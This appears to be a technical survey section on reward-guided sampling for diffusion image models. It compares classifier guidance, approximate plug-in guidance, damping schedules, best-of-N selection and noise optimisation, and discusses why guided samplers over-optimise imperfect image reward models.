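Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, uses the special case where the reward is the log-probability of a label y and λ = 1. Then hₜ(xₜ) is the probability of y given the noisy image, which a classifier trained on noisy images estimates. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) describes how users multiply the classifier's gradient by a strength w to get more recognisable but less varied images. The result is no longer exact when w differs from 1, because averaging probabilities raised to the power w is not the same as raising their average to that power. An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean images, so it cannot simply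 replace one trained on noisy images.

The usual shortcut is to score the one-step estimate x̂₀ and use λ · ∇r(x̂₀) as guidance, with the gradient taken with respect to xₜ. This needs no extra training, but it scores the average of the possible clean images instead of averaging their scores. *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the exact term with the average reward and the reward of the average, and points out that the three have different gradients.

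Suppose the base model produces −1 and +1 equally often and the reward is r(x) = x². Both outputs have a reward of 1, so the exact guidance is zero. But at αₜ = 0.5, xₜ = 0.5 and λ = 1, x̂₀ is 0.61 and the shortcut adds 1.08 to a base score of −0.14. It pushes the sample away from x̂₀, an average that could never be an output. The shortcut is exact in the Gaussian example with a linear reward, but with a quadratic reward it makes the samples much too similar, as *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) shows for a closely related method.

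### One guided step and its cost

With the one-step estimate, a guided step goes as follows:

1. Run the diffusion network on xₜ to get ε̂, and keep the output of every layer in memory.
2. Calculate x̂₀ from xₜ and ε̂. If the generator works in a compressed space, decode x̂₀ into pixels.
3. Compute the reward of the decoded image.
4. Backpropagate from the reward through the reward model, the decoder and the diffusion network to get the gradient with respect to xₜ.
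5. Take the ordinary denoising step and add the gradient, multiplied by a chosen step size.

The backward pass through a network takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass when only the input's gradient is needed. A guided run therefore needs at least twice the computation of an unguided run with the same number of steps, although both have the same NFE. Memory can be a tighter limit. An unguided sampler can discard each layer's output once the next layers have used it, but a guided sampler must keep these outputs until step 4. It can clear them after each sampling step, so the memory required does not grow with the number of steps. Optimising the initial noise, by contrast, requires derivatives through the whole run.

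The chain rule shows what the backward pass through the diffusion network contributes. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, relate it to the covariance of the clean images that could have produced xₜ. For a perfect network,

gradient with respect to xₜ = √αₜ / (1 − αₜ) · Cov(x₀ | xₜ) · (gradient of r at x̂₀)

The covariance extends a correction in one part of a sample to the parts that vary with it. Shen and colleagues saw the effect of omitting it when they guided a model of human motion towards a target position. The reward depended only on the last frame, so its gradient with respect to x̂₀ was zero for every other frame. A method that applied this gradient without backpropagating through the diffusion network changed only the last frame and did not reliably reach the target. Backpropagating through the network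 also adjusted the earlier frames, because a person's positions over time are correlated.

Newer methods try to avoid the full backward pass while keeping this effect. Jeon and Kim describe two, LAGS and QGF, that replace the derivative of x̂₀ with a finite difference or the identity. Their own method, RadAG, computes an exact gradient, but only with respect to the attention scores in one late block of the network.

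### Guidance as regularised optimisation

The usual guidance term is not exact, so it is unclear what a guided sampler produces. Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) answer this in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* for a simplified setting, where the data lie in a linear subspace of a much larger space, much as realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrays of pixels.

Adding the reward's gradient directly to the noisy sample can push the output off the subspace containing the data. If the reward is linear and its gradient is perpendicular to the subspace, the final error is proportional to the gradient and does not vanish. Differentiating the reward through x̂₀ keeps the guidance term inside the subspace for any distribution of data within it. In the covariance formula, the covariance multiplies the perpendicular parts of the gradient by zero because the possible clean samples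 do not vary in those directions.

Their main theorem is about a procedure with several rounds of generation:

1. Generate a batch of samples, without guidance in the first round.
2. Calculate the reward's gradient g at the mean of the batch.
3. Generate the next batch with guidance that reduces (y − g · x̂₀)², where y is a target value, and return to step 2.

Guo and colleagues prove that the mean of the generated distribution approaches the point in the subspace that maximises

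r(x) − (κ/2) · (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the pre-training data, and κ sets the strength of the regulariser. The regulariser penalises distance from μ, measured in standard deviations of the data. If the data have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, moving one unit is penalised 16 times as much in the second direction. The reward can therefore move the output far only in directions where the data already vary widely.

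The proof assumes that the reward is concave, that its slope changes at a rate of at most L, measured on the same scale, and that κ is greater than L. It also requires suitable guidance strengths, targets and batch sizes, and a network whose score estimate is a linear function of xₜ. Each round then multiplies the error by roughly L/κ.

A linear score amounts to treating the data as Gaussian. For a Gaussian base p(x), log( p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) ) equals λ times the objective above with κ = 1/λ, plus a constant, so the regularised optimum is the peak of the reward-tilted distribution. Because κ must exceed L, the guarantee covers only λ below 1/L, and it applies to the average output, not to individual samples. A Gaussian also has a single mode, unlike a distribution of images.

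Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that some regularisation remains without these assumptions. In a simulation with a nonlinear network, the reward levelled off below its maximum. It also levelled off when they guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a synthetic reward, an image classifier whose final layer had random weights. Stronger guidance raised the plateau, but the images changed from photographs with detailed backgrounds to abstract, stylised pictures. The regulariser limits how far the reward can rise but does not ensure that the images stay realistic. In the simulation, the researchers reached the unregularised maximum only by fine-tuning the model on its own samples, which also increased the error outside the subspace.

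### Accurate rewards with misleading gradients

The optimisation view takes the reward's gradient as given, but training normally penalises errors in the outputs of reward models and classifiers, not in their gradients. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward plus 0.01 · sin(1000 · x₁), where x₁ is the brightness of one pixel. Its value is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope along x₁ can be off by 10.

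Image classifiers have a similar weakness. An adversarial attack follows a classifier's gradient to find a barely visible change that alters the predicted label. Ho and Salimans pointed out that classifier guidance resembles such an attack, and asked whether guidance improved FID and the Inception Score only because both metrics rely on classifiers. Their alternative, classifier-free guidance, runs one diffusion network with and without the label and combines the estimates as (1 + w) · ε̂(with label) − w · ε̂(without label). It uses no classifier gradient but produced a similar trade-off between quality and variety, so such gains can occur without an attack. However, it works only for conditions the diffusion model was trained on, so it cannot replace guidance by an arbitrary reward.

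Shen and colleagues found clearer signs of adversarial gradients when they guided an ImageNet diffusion model with a ResNet-50 classifier trained on clean images. In one failed attempt to generate an indigo bird, the classifier's loss still fell to a low value. They then removed the diffusion model and followed the gradients of several classifiers for 1,000 steps from a random background. A classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks produced recognisable birds. A time-dependent classifier, trained on images at every noise level, produced pictures that resembled the target, while the ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable.

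Training on noisy images helps because noise smooths the loss. Shen and colleagues prove that if a loss is bounded by C, averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ limits its slope to about 0.8 · C/σ. With C = 1, the limit is 1.6 at σ = 0.5 but 80 at σ = 0.01. The guarantee is therefore weakest near the end of sampling, when there is little noise left and fine texture forms.

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, combined training on noisy images with adversarial training. They added noise to each training image, changed it slightly further to make the classifier mislabel it, and trained the classifier to give the right label anyway. They compared this classifier with an ordinary time-dependent one on ImageNet, using each to guide a diffusion model that already received the class label.

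| Guidance strength | Ordinary classifier: precision / recall | Robust classifier: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 / 0.37 | 0.89 / 0.39 |

With either classifier, stronger guidance made the images more realistic but less varied. The robust classifier had slightly better precision and recall at each strength from 1 upwards. At its best strength, the ordinary classifier reduced FID from 5.91 to 2.97, and the robust one to 2.85. In a survey of 200 image pairs, most raters with a preference chose the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. Adversarial training noticeably improved the images, but guidance with an ordinary time-dependent classifier accounted for most of the reduction in FID.

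Kawar and colleagues also cite a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss. The proof adds the same function to every class's raw score. That function cancels when the scores are converted to probabilities, so it does not change the log-probability gradient that guidance uses. The stronger evidence against ordinary classifiers comes from experiments.

These experiments used older models, but the problem persists with newer reward models. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with the gradient of HPS v2.1, a human-preference model, often raised the HPS score while other rewards and visual quality got worse. Reward models tended to be least robust where their loss changed sharply. Reward exploitation also has causes other than misleading gradients, since Dandapanthula and Boffi show that approximate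 guidance over-optimises even a simple quadratic reward.

### Remedies

Robust training requires a new reward model, so it is often easier to smooth the gradient of an existing one. Shen and colleagues apply random shifts, cut-outs, and changes of size and colour to x̂₀, then average the gradients. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions tends to lose its effect under these changes, while a bird stays recognisable. With this averaging, the ordinary ResNet-50's gradients began to show the target's colour and shape. Ten variations increased the time per denoising step by only about 6%, from 0.54 to 0.57 seconds, because the diffusion network was much larger than the guidance network. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* applies the same idea to the reward model, flattening it by perturbing its weights and inputs.

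The step size also matters. Shen and colleagues multiply the gradient by the length of the noise estimate and divide it by the gradient's squared length, so the step is longer where the slope is shallow. They added both changes to FreeDoM, an earlier guidance method. When they guided a face generator with sketches, the distance from the sketch fell from 34.2 to 30.4 and FID fell from 52.2 to 41.3. With text guidance on ImageNet, the score from a larger CLIP model than the one used for guidance rose from 25.9 to 27.7. This score is better evidence than the one being optimised, although the two CLIP models may share flaws.

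In the human-motion experiments, where the reward was a formula rather than a network, Shen and colleagues tested the new step size without the random variations. For a walking person, this change alone reduced the target error from 1.64 to 0.43 and the penalty for hitting obstacles from 7.55 to 0.31. Some failures of guidance therefore come from poor optimisation rather than adversarial gradients.

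Another remedy is to repeat steps, which researchers call time travel. After a guided step, the sampler adds enough noise to return to the previous noise level and takes the step again. The added noise can erase a faint adversarial pattern, and the diffusion model then fills in new detail, while larger changes such as the object's outline are more likely to survive. Shen and colleagues prove that each repetition brings the samples closer to the correct distribution, apart from the error of using finite steps. But for realistic image sizes the guaranteed improvement is almost zero, so the theorem does not explain how well the technique works. Repetition also increases the computation, by a factor of about 5.5 in FreeDoM's ImageNet setting, which repeats about half the steps ten times.

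Projection returns a modified image to the set of realistic ones. Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD) changes x̂₀ along the reward's gradient, then uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to remove changes that real images would not contain. This avoids backpropagation through the diffusion network but requires a suitable autoencoder, which the motion model lacked. Projection also cannot remove an exploit that looks like a plausible image. Similarly, under Guo and colleagues' subspace result, the output stays in the subspace but can still move to a bad point within it.

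### What selection avoids

Best-of-N compares reward values and never uses the gradient. If the proxy is within 0.01 of the true reward for every output, the selected output's true reward is at most 0.02 below that of the best candidate, however sharply the proxy's error changes between outputs. An adversarial pattern can be selected only if the base model generates it, and one that requires thousands of pixels to have particular values would practically never appear among the candidates. Gradient guidance can build the same pattern step by step. This difference fits a hypothesis from earlier work, cited in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that fine-tuning methods with direct access to reward gradients are more prone to reward exploitation.

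Selection offers no such protection when the reward values themselves are wrong, as in the rare-exploit example, even if the reward's gradient is smooth. It also cannot make distinctions that the reward misses. If a scorer gives a cat below a table the same reward as a cat on top of it, drawing more images does not help selection choose the right one. In Shen and colleagues' text-guided experiments, no method reliably followed prompts with words such as "below", which they attribute to CLIP itself.

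## Why approximate guidance overshoots and cannot choose between modes

Guidance can go wrong even when the reward is accurate and its gradient is smooth, because practical samplers approximate the exact guidance term, ∇ log hₜ(xₜ). Dandapanthula and Boffi studied a common approximation on Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians. In these cases the reward-tilted distribution has a formula, so any departure from that distribution must come from the approximation. They found that guided samples cluster too tightly within a mode, and that guidance can fail to move them to the better mode.

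### A Gaussian base with a quadratic reward

Suppose that the base distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, and that the reward is r(x) = −(x − a)², which is highest at the target a. Multiplying the base density by exp(λ · r(x)) gives another Gaussian, with

mean = μ + (a − μ) · 2λv / (1 + 2λv)

variance = v / (1 + 2λv)

In several dimensions, the same formulas hold along each principal axis of the data.

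For the plug-in estimate, the sampler uses the base model to draw k clean samples, called particles, given xₜ. It replaces hₜ(xₜ) with the average of exp(λ · reward) over the particles, then differentiates the logarithm of that average by backpropagating through the process that generated them. Each particle takes extra network runs, so k is usually small. Many small sampling steps average out the particles' randomness but do not remove the bias from taking the logarithm of an average.

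With one particle, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so on average the sampler follows the gradient of λ · E[ r(x₀) | xₜ ], the expected reward scaled by λ. In the Gaussian example, the usual shortcut of scoring x̂₀ gives the same gradient because the spread of the particles does not depend on xₜ. The one-particle results therefore apply to that shortcut too.

Dandapanthula and Boffi solved the equations for a deterministic sampler whose guidance follows the memoryless noise schedule. With c = λv, one-particle guidance produces a Gaussian with

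mean = μ + (a − μ) · 2√c · e^(−c) · ∫₀^√c e^(u²) du

variance = v · e^(−2c)

| λv | Share of the way to the target, exact | Same, one particle | Share of variance left, exact | Same, one particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |

At λv = 1, the exact tilt moves the mean two-thirds of the way to the target, while one-particle guidance overshoots the target by 8%. Under guidance, the mean passes the target once λv exceeds about 0.85. The loss of variance is more serious at large λ, because the variance falls exponentially when it should fall roughly as 1/λ.

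One-particle guidance overshoots because it pushes too hard while much of the noise remains. Let m and w be the mean and variance of the clean samples that xₜ could lead to. One-particle guidance is proportional to a − m, and exact guidance to (a − m)/(1 + 2λw). The exact term is smaller because exp(λ · reward) gives more weight to clean samples that are already near the target a, which leaves less distance to cover.

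The difference builds up during sampling. Let ψ be the squared correlation between the noisy sample and the final one in an unguided run. It rises from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears, and w = v(1 − ψ). Relative to an unguided run, one-particle guidance lowers the log variance at a constant rate of 2λv as ψ increases, which multiplies the final variance by e^(−2λv). Exact guidance lowers it at a rate of 2λv / (1 + 2λv(1 − ψ)), for a total reduction of log(1 + 2λv).

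Whether the guidance overshoots the target depends on the sampler. If we solve the same equations for a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, one-particle guidance moves the mean 1 − e^(−2c) of the way and leaves (1 − e^(−4c))/(4c) of the variance. At λv = 1, these are 0.86 and 0.25. The guidance is still too strong, but it never carries the mean past the target. The two samplers give the same result only when the guidance is exact.

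Flow map reward guidance shrinks the variance too much, but it doesn't overshoot the mean. It scores the one clean sample that the deterministic sampler would reach from xₜ. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that it moves the mean a fraction 1 − e^(−πλ√v) of the way and multiplies the variance by e^(−2πλ√v). With λ = v = 1, only 0.2% of the variance is left.

### Why more particles help so little

With k particles, the guidance term is a weighted average of the particles' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(λ · reward). Each particle equals m + √w · ε, where ε is a standard Gaussian draw. Adding particles can therefore change the guidance only through the weighted average of the k values of ε. That average cannot exceed the largest of the k values, which has an expected value of at most √(2 log k).

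Dandapanthula and Boffi extend this bound to the whole sampling process. They prove that each output of the k-particle sampler can be paired with an output of the one-particle sampler that is at most a constant times √(log k) away. Doubling this limit requires raising k to the fourth power, for example from 8 to 4,096.

The required correction can be much larger. Exact guidance uses the mean of the reweighted clean samples, which lies 2λ√w · |a − m| / (1 + 2λw) standard deviations from m. For λ = w = 1 and a target 6 units away, this is 4 standard deviations. √(2 log k) must then reach 4, so that step requires at least e⁸, or about 3,000, particles. If the target is only 1 unit away, the reweighted mean is 0.67 standard deviations from m, and a handful of particles may be enough. The estimate converges to exact guidance as k goes to infinity.

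The bias also depends on the reward and the estimator. For a linear reward and a Gaussian base, all particles have the same gradient, so the weights don't matter and the plug-in estimate is unbiased. *Steepest Guidance* shows that another estimator, REINFORCE, can be strongly biased in this case. REINFORCE multiplies each particle's exponentiated reward by the gradient of its log-probability given xₜ, so it does not need a differentiable reward.

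*Steepest Guidance* avoids the logarithm by following the gradient of the expected reward, which a few particles can estimate without bias. The paper proves that following this gradient raises the expected reward. However, one-particle plug-in guidance follows the same gradient on average, so estimating it without bias does not produce the reward-tilted distribution. In the Gaussian example, where the method uses a sampler that adds fresh noise, the samples again move 0.86 of the distance and have 0.25 of the variance.

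### Stronger guidance than the user asked for

Much of the overshoot amounts to using a larger λ than intended. Suppose that v = 1, λ = 1 and the target is 2 units from the base mean. The exact tilt has an expected reward of −0.78 and a KL divergence of 1.1 nats from the base. One-particle guidance with the deterministic sampler has an expected reward of −0.16 and a divergence of 2.9 nats. An exact tilt with λ of about 4 would also reach −0.16, but with a divergence of 2.2 nats. The approximation therefore acts like a roughly fourfold increase in λ, plus extra divergence that doesn't raise the expected reward.

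Someone who tunes λ by looking at the outputs would correct part of this bias without knowing about it. But no constant λ gives the right distribution. To move the mean two-thirds of the way, one-particle guidance needs λ = 0.44, which leaves 0.41 of the variance instead of the correct 0.33. If it is tuned to match the mean of the exact tilt at λ = 5, it leaves 0.24 of the variance instead of 0.09.

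### Choosing between two modes

Dandapanthula and Boffi's second result concerns a base distribution with two equally likely Gaussian modes, one centred at a positive value and the other at its negative. The reward is 0 for positive outputs and −R for negative ones. They prove that the probability of a positive output is

- 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) under the reward-tilted distribution,
- 1/2 under plug-in guidance with any finite number of particles,
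- 1 − 2^(−N) when one runs plug-in guidance N times and keeps the output with the highest reward.

With λR = 5, the tilt gives a positive output 99.3% of the time, but guidance with one particle did so 50.2% of the time in a simulation. Choosing the best of four guided runs gave a positive output in 93.1% of 1,000 trials, close to the predicted 93.8%.

The proof for plug-in guidance relies entirely on the reward being a step function, which has zero slope except at the jump. The reward gradient is therefore zero at every particle, and the guided sampler is identical to the unguided one. The true hₜ is smooth and increases as xₜ moves to the right, because a positive output becomes more likely, but differentiating the reward at each particle misses this effect. REINFORCE would capture it because it uses reward values, so the theorem does not cover every form of approximate guidance.

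A smooth reward gives one-particle guidance some signal about which mode is better. Let P be the probability that xₜ leads to the better mode, and Δ the difference in reward between the modes. If the reward is nearly constant within each mode, exact guidance follows the gradient of log(1 − P + P · e^(λΔ)), while one-particle guidance follows λΔ · ∇P on average. For a sample that is almost certain to end in the worse mode, exact guidance is (e^(λΔ) − 1) · ∇P. At λΔ = 5, this is 147 · ∇P, compared with 5 · ∇P for one particle. One-particle guidance therefore favours the better mode, but far too weakly to redirect samples heading for the worse one. In Dandapanthula and Boffi's simulation with a smooth bump as the reward, guided samples were skewed towards the better mode and best-of-N concentrated them further, which is consistent with this explanation.

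Best-of-N makes up for the weak push but does not sample the modes in the same proportions as the tilt. In the step example, the proportions match only if 2^N = 1 + e^(λR), which requires N of about 7 when λR = 5. When the modes are almost equally good (λR = 0.1), the tilt picks the better one 52% of the time, while best-of-8 picks it 99.6% of the time. Best-of-N also needs the better mode to be reasonably common. If only 1% of runs reach it, best-of-100 finds it 63% of the time.

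### Damping the reward

In the Gaussian example, exact guidance is one-particle guidance divided by 1 + 2λw. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore propose replacing λ with a value that changes during sampling:

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λw), where w = v(1 − αₜ) / (1 − αₜ + αₜv)

With λ = v = 1, the scale starts at 1/3, reaches 1/2 when signal and noise have equal weight, and ends at 1. This scaling recovers the exact tilt for a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and takes no extra computation. Real images do not have a single variance, so v is treated as a setting to tune.

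Damping cannot fix the choice between modes, because scaling down a gradient that is already zero or very weak does not help. It also cannot correct flow map reward guidance, whose error is not a multiple of the correct guidance. Damping also leaves the guidance strongest near the end of sampling, when adversarial patterns in a neural reward's gradient are hardest to suppress.

Researchers who reconstruct images from blurred or partial measurements had already met the same problem. *Enhancing Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems with Covariance-Aware Posterior Sampling* (2024) notes that DPS, a widely used guidance method, treats x̂₀ as the only possible clean image and so ignores the uncertainty about x₀, which is largest early in sampling. ΠGDM, a method from 2023, accounts for that uncertainty. Damping does this too. A quadratic reward is, up to a constant, the log-probability of measuring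 a with noise variance 1/(2λ), and damping adds w to that variance. One could estimate w from the model instead of tuning it by hand. *Improving Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems Using Optimal Posterior Covariance* (2024) predicts this variance and checks the predictions against the denoiser's squared errors.

### The checkerboard and FLUX.1 experiments

The results of the checkerboard experiment can be compared with an exact answer. The base model samples evenly from 18 squares of a two-dimensional checkerboard, and the reward is a smooth bump with a maximum of 1. Dandapanthula and Boffi drew 5,000 samples per method with λ = 10 and measured the mean reward and the total variance.

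| Method | Mean reward | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| One particle | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Eight particles | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best-of-2, one particle | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best-of-4, one particle | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best-of-4, one particle, damped | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Guidance alone gives too little reward and too much spread here, the reverse of the single-Gaussian result, because too many samples stay in distant squares. Adding best-of-4 selection overshoots, and damping brings the result back close to the tilt. Undamped best-of-2 comes almost as close with half as many runs, so this experiment supports selection more clearly than damping. Close agreement on two summary numbers also doesn't establish that the distributions match.

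The experiments on FLUX.1-dev are mostly illustrative. Each comparison uses four images per setting, without human ratings or a held-out reward. With the reward for brightness in one corner, damping kept the welder that ordinary guidance removed. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damping left the fur orange and turned the sweater and background blue. With ImageReward, damping kept details of the prompt that ordinary guidance lost, such as an archaeologist's brush.

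The settings also make it hard to tell whether the schedule helped. Most of the damped runs used λ = 100 and v = 0.01. With those values, the formula gives a scale of about 33 until signal and noise have equal weight, and guidance acted on only five steps. Damping may therefore have worked much like a smaller constant λ. Dandapanthula and Boffi did compare it with ordinary guidance at a lower λ, usually 50 but 30 in two cases. They also rescaled every gradient to unit length, which departs from the theory and already weakens the guidance.

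In one FLUX.1 experiment, the prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign, and the reward was the log-odds that a vision-language model would answer "yes" when asked whether the sign clearly read "ECLIPSE". The table gives the average probability of "yes" over 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 78.1% | 88.5% | 90.4% |
| One particle | 62.6% | 84.0% | 90.1% |
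| Eight particles | 77.6% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| One particle, damped | 82.6% | 88.7% | 91.4% |

Ordinary guidance lowered the probability it was supposed to raise. This looks more like failed optimisation than reward hacking, as Dandapanthula and Boffi call it, because the score fell. Damping prevented the fall, although its lead over no guidance is within the margin of error. Selection made a bigger difference than any form of guidance. Generating one image with eight particles takes about as long as generating five without guidance, and the best of four unguided images scored 88.5%, compared with 77.6%.

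### How much exploitation comes from the approximation

Dandapanthula and Boffi conclude that reward hacking arises from the plug-in approximation, even with simple rewards. Their proofs show that approximate guidance can push much harder than λ implies even when the reward has no flaws, but whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. The Gaussian example has no separate true reward that could fall, so it shows that samples move too far from the base distribution and lose variety, but not that they lose quality.

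In practice the two causes probably combine, because a flawed reward does more damage under stronger optimisation and the approximation makes the optimisation stronger than the user intended. Exact guidance would remove the excess optimisation but not the flaw in the reward. The corner-brightness reward, for example, does not depend on whether the image shows a welder, so even an exact tilt would favour images without one at a large enough λ if they scored higher. A flawed reward can also do damage in best-of-N, where the true reward can fall as N grows even though the method uses no approximate gradient.

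### When exact tilting is computationally hard

A better approximation cannot always solve the problem, because sampling from the exact tilt is sometimes computationally intractable. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) determines which quadratic rewards allow an efficient algorithm, assuming the diffusion model's scores are exact.

Linear rewards are easy. For r(x) = b · x, the score of the noisy tilted distribution is

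b/√αₜ + (base score at xₜ + b · (1 − αₜ)/√αₜ)

The sampler runs the network on a shifted input and adds a constant, without backpropagation or particles. This works because multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only moves its centre.

Sampling from the tilt can be hard when the reward penalises distance from a target, even if the reward depends on a single direction in the data. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be given plus or minus signs so that the total is zero. For example, 3, 1, 1, 2, 1 has the solution 3 + 1 − 1 − 2 − 1 = 0. Suppose the base distribution chooses the signs for d numbers at random, and the reward is −(d + 5) · (total)². Every solution has a weight of 1, and every other choice of signs has a weight of at most e^(−(d+5)). There are at most 2^d other choices, so their combined weight is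 below 0.01. A sampler for the tilt would therefore almost always return a solution if one exists. The partition problem is NP-hard, so an efficient sampler would yield efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, and nobody has found such algorithms.

This reward has the same form as the one in the Gaussian example, where the exact guidance term is a short formula. Guidance is hard here because the base distribution has 2^d separate modes, of which perhaps only two are good. Best-of-N might also need around 2^d samples to find a good one. The proof requires extremely large numbers in the reward, since the partition problem is easy when the numbers are small. Moitra and colleagues think tilting stays hard for moderate rewards but have not proved it. The result is also worst-case, so it does not imply that tilting an ordinary image model is this difficult.

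Quadratic rewards that grow with distance from the origin are tractable if they depend on only a few directions. The exponential of such a reward is a weighted average of exponentials of linear functions, so the algorithm picks a linear reward at random with the right probability and samples from its tilt. The running time grows exponentially with the number of directions, and without a limit on that number the problem is again NP-hard. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), by the same three researchers, extends the method to all sufficiently smooth convex rewards that depend on a few directions.

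They also show that the difficulty depends on how one measures distance from the base model. The Wasserstein distance, unlike KL divergence, measures how far samples have to move. With a Wasserstein penalty, the best method is to draw a base sample and move it to the point that best balances reward against distance moved. This is efficient for rewards that penalise distance from a target, although the same kind of reward can be intractable with a KL penalty.

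The two penalties lead to different outputs. In an example from Moitra and colleagues, the base distribution has two equally likely modes at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². With the KL penalty, about 89% of the samples come from the right-hand mode. With the Wasserstein penalty, every sample moves halfway towards 2, so the left-hand mode is centred at 0, where the base density is about 3% of its peak.

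## Optimising the initial noise by gradient

Gradient guidance has to forecast the reward while the image is still noisy, and much of its error comes from that forecast. Noise optimisation scores finished images instead. Write G(z) for the image that the sampler produces from noise z. The aim is to find a z with a high reward r(G(z)), starting from a random Gaussian vector:

1. Run the sampler from z and score the finished image.
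2. Backpropagate from the reward through the reward model and every denoising step, which gives the gradient with respect to z.
3. Move z a short way along this gradient and return to step 1.

### The cost of differentiating through the sampler

With a 50-step sampler, each update of the noise takes 50 network runs, and ordinary backpropagation would keep the activations of all 50 in memory. For their Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) method, Tang and colleagues use gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass. Their runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 then fit in 15 to 20 GB of memory. The recomputation takes time, and Ma and colleagues estimate that an update takes about three times as much computation as generating an image.

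DNO also adjusts the fresh noise that a stochastic sampler adds at every step, which raises the number of adjustable values from 16,384 to more than 800,000. Tang and colleagues found that the reward rose much faster this way than when they adjusted only the initial noise of a deterministic sampler. The maximum reward is also at least as high, because some choice of the added noise reproduces any deterministic path.

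If the gradient of r(G(z)) changes at a rate of at most L, each update with a step size ℓ below 2/L raises the expected reward by at least (ℓ − ℓ²L/2) times the average squared length of the gradient. This theorem concerns only the proxy reward, as does the table below, where each row shows the reward that the method maximised.

| Reward | No optimisation (2 s) | DNO, 1 min | DNO, 3 min | DNO, 5 min | Best-of-N, 10 min |
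|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.37 | 5.75 | 7.20 | 8.59 | 6.53 |
| HPSv2 | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.303 | 0.324 | 0.298 |
| PickScore | 21.11 | 21.25 | 23.17 | 25.13 | 22.09 |

Best-of-N can try roughly 300 images in ten minutes, but DNO overtakes it within three minutes. With 20 denoising steps instead of 50, DNO reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.77 in one minute.

### One-step generators

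Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, greatly reduced the compute needed for noise optimisation by applying it to distilled generators, which imitate a multi-step diffusion model in a single network run. Each update needs only one forward and one backward pass, and the gradient cannot explode or vanish across dozens of steps. Fifty updates take 20 to 50 seconds, whereas DOODL, an earlier method that differentiates through 50 denoising steps, takes 20 minutes and 40 GB of memory. When both maximised CLIPScore, DOODL raised it by 0.03 and ReNO by 0.12, although they used different base models.

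ReNO normally maximises a weighted sum of ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and returns the highest-scoring image from the 50 updates. Combining rewards makes it harder to exploit a flaw in any one of them. With SD-Turbo as the generator, optimising CLIPScore alone lowered the Aesthetic Score from 5.65 to 5.48, while optimising all four rewards together raised it to 5.70 and gave the most accurate colours, shapes and textures.

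The GenEval benchmark is better evidence of real improvement because it checks images with an object detector instead of a preference model. The table gives scores before and after ReNO.

| Generator | Overall | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.60 | 0.07 → 0.12 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.54 → 0.65 | 0.45 → 0.68 | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| HyperSDXL | 0.56 → 0.65 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.10 → 0.17 |
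| FLUX-schnell | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.79 | 0.18 → 0.21 |

Optimisation did little to improve the positioning of objects. Eyring and colleagues suspect that the reward models are poor at judging how objects relate to one another. In a user study, people preferred the optimised images to SD-Turbo's original ones 77% of the time.

Optimisation also made the images more varied. The average similarity between SD-Turbo images from 50 different starting points fell from 0.38 to 0.25 on one measure, about the same as for the 50-step model. Best-of-N reduces variety, but gradient ascent starts from a different random vector each time and may stop at a different local maximum.

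### How far gradient ascent can move the output

The example of a standard Gaussian base with reward r(x) = x also shows that gradient updates can raise the reward much more than selection can. If the sampler returns its noise unchanged, the gradient is 1 everywhere, so 100 updates of size 0.1 add 10 to every starting point. The outputs follow a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, at a KL divergence of 10²/2 = 50 nats from the base. A base sample exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws, so best-of-N would need about that many draws to find one.

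The new distribution is also exactly the reward-tilted distribution with λ = 10, so no distribution with the same expected reward has a smaller divergence. The danger is how quickly the divergence grows. Another 100 updates would raise it from 50 to 200 nats, whereas doubling N adds at most 0.7 nats to the divergence of best-of-N.

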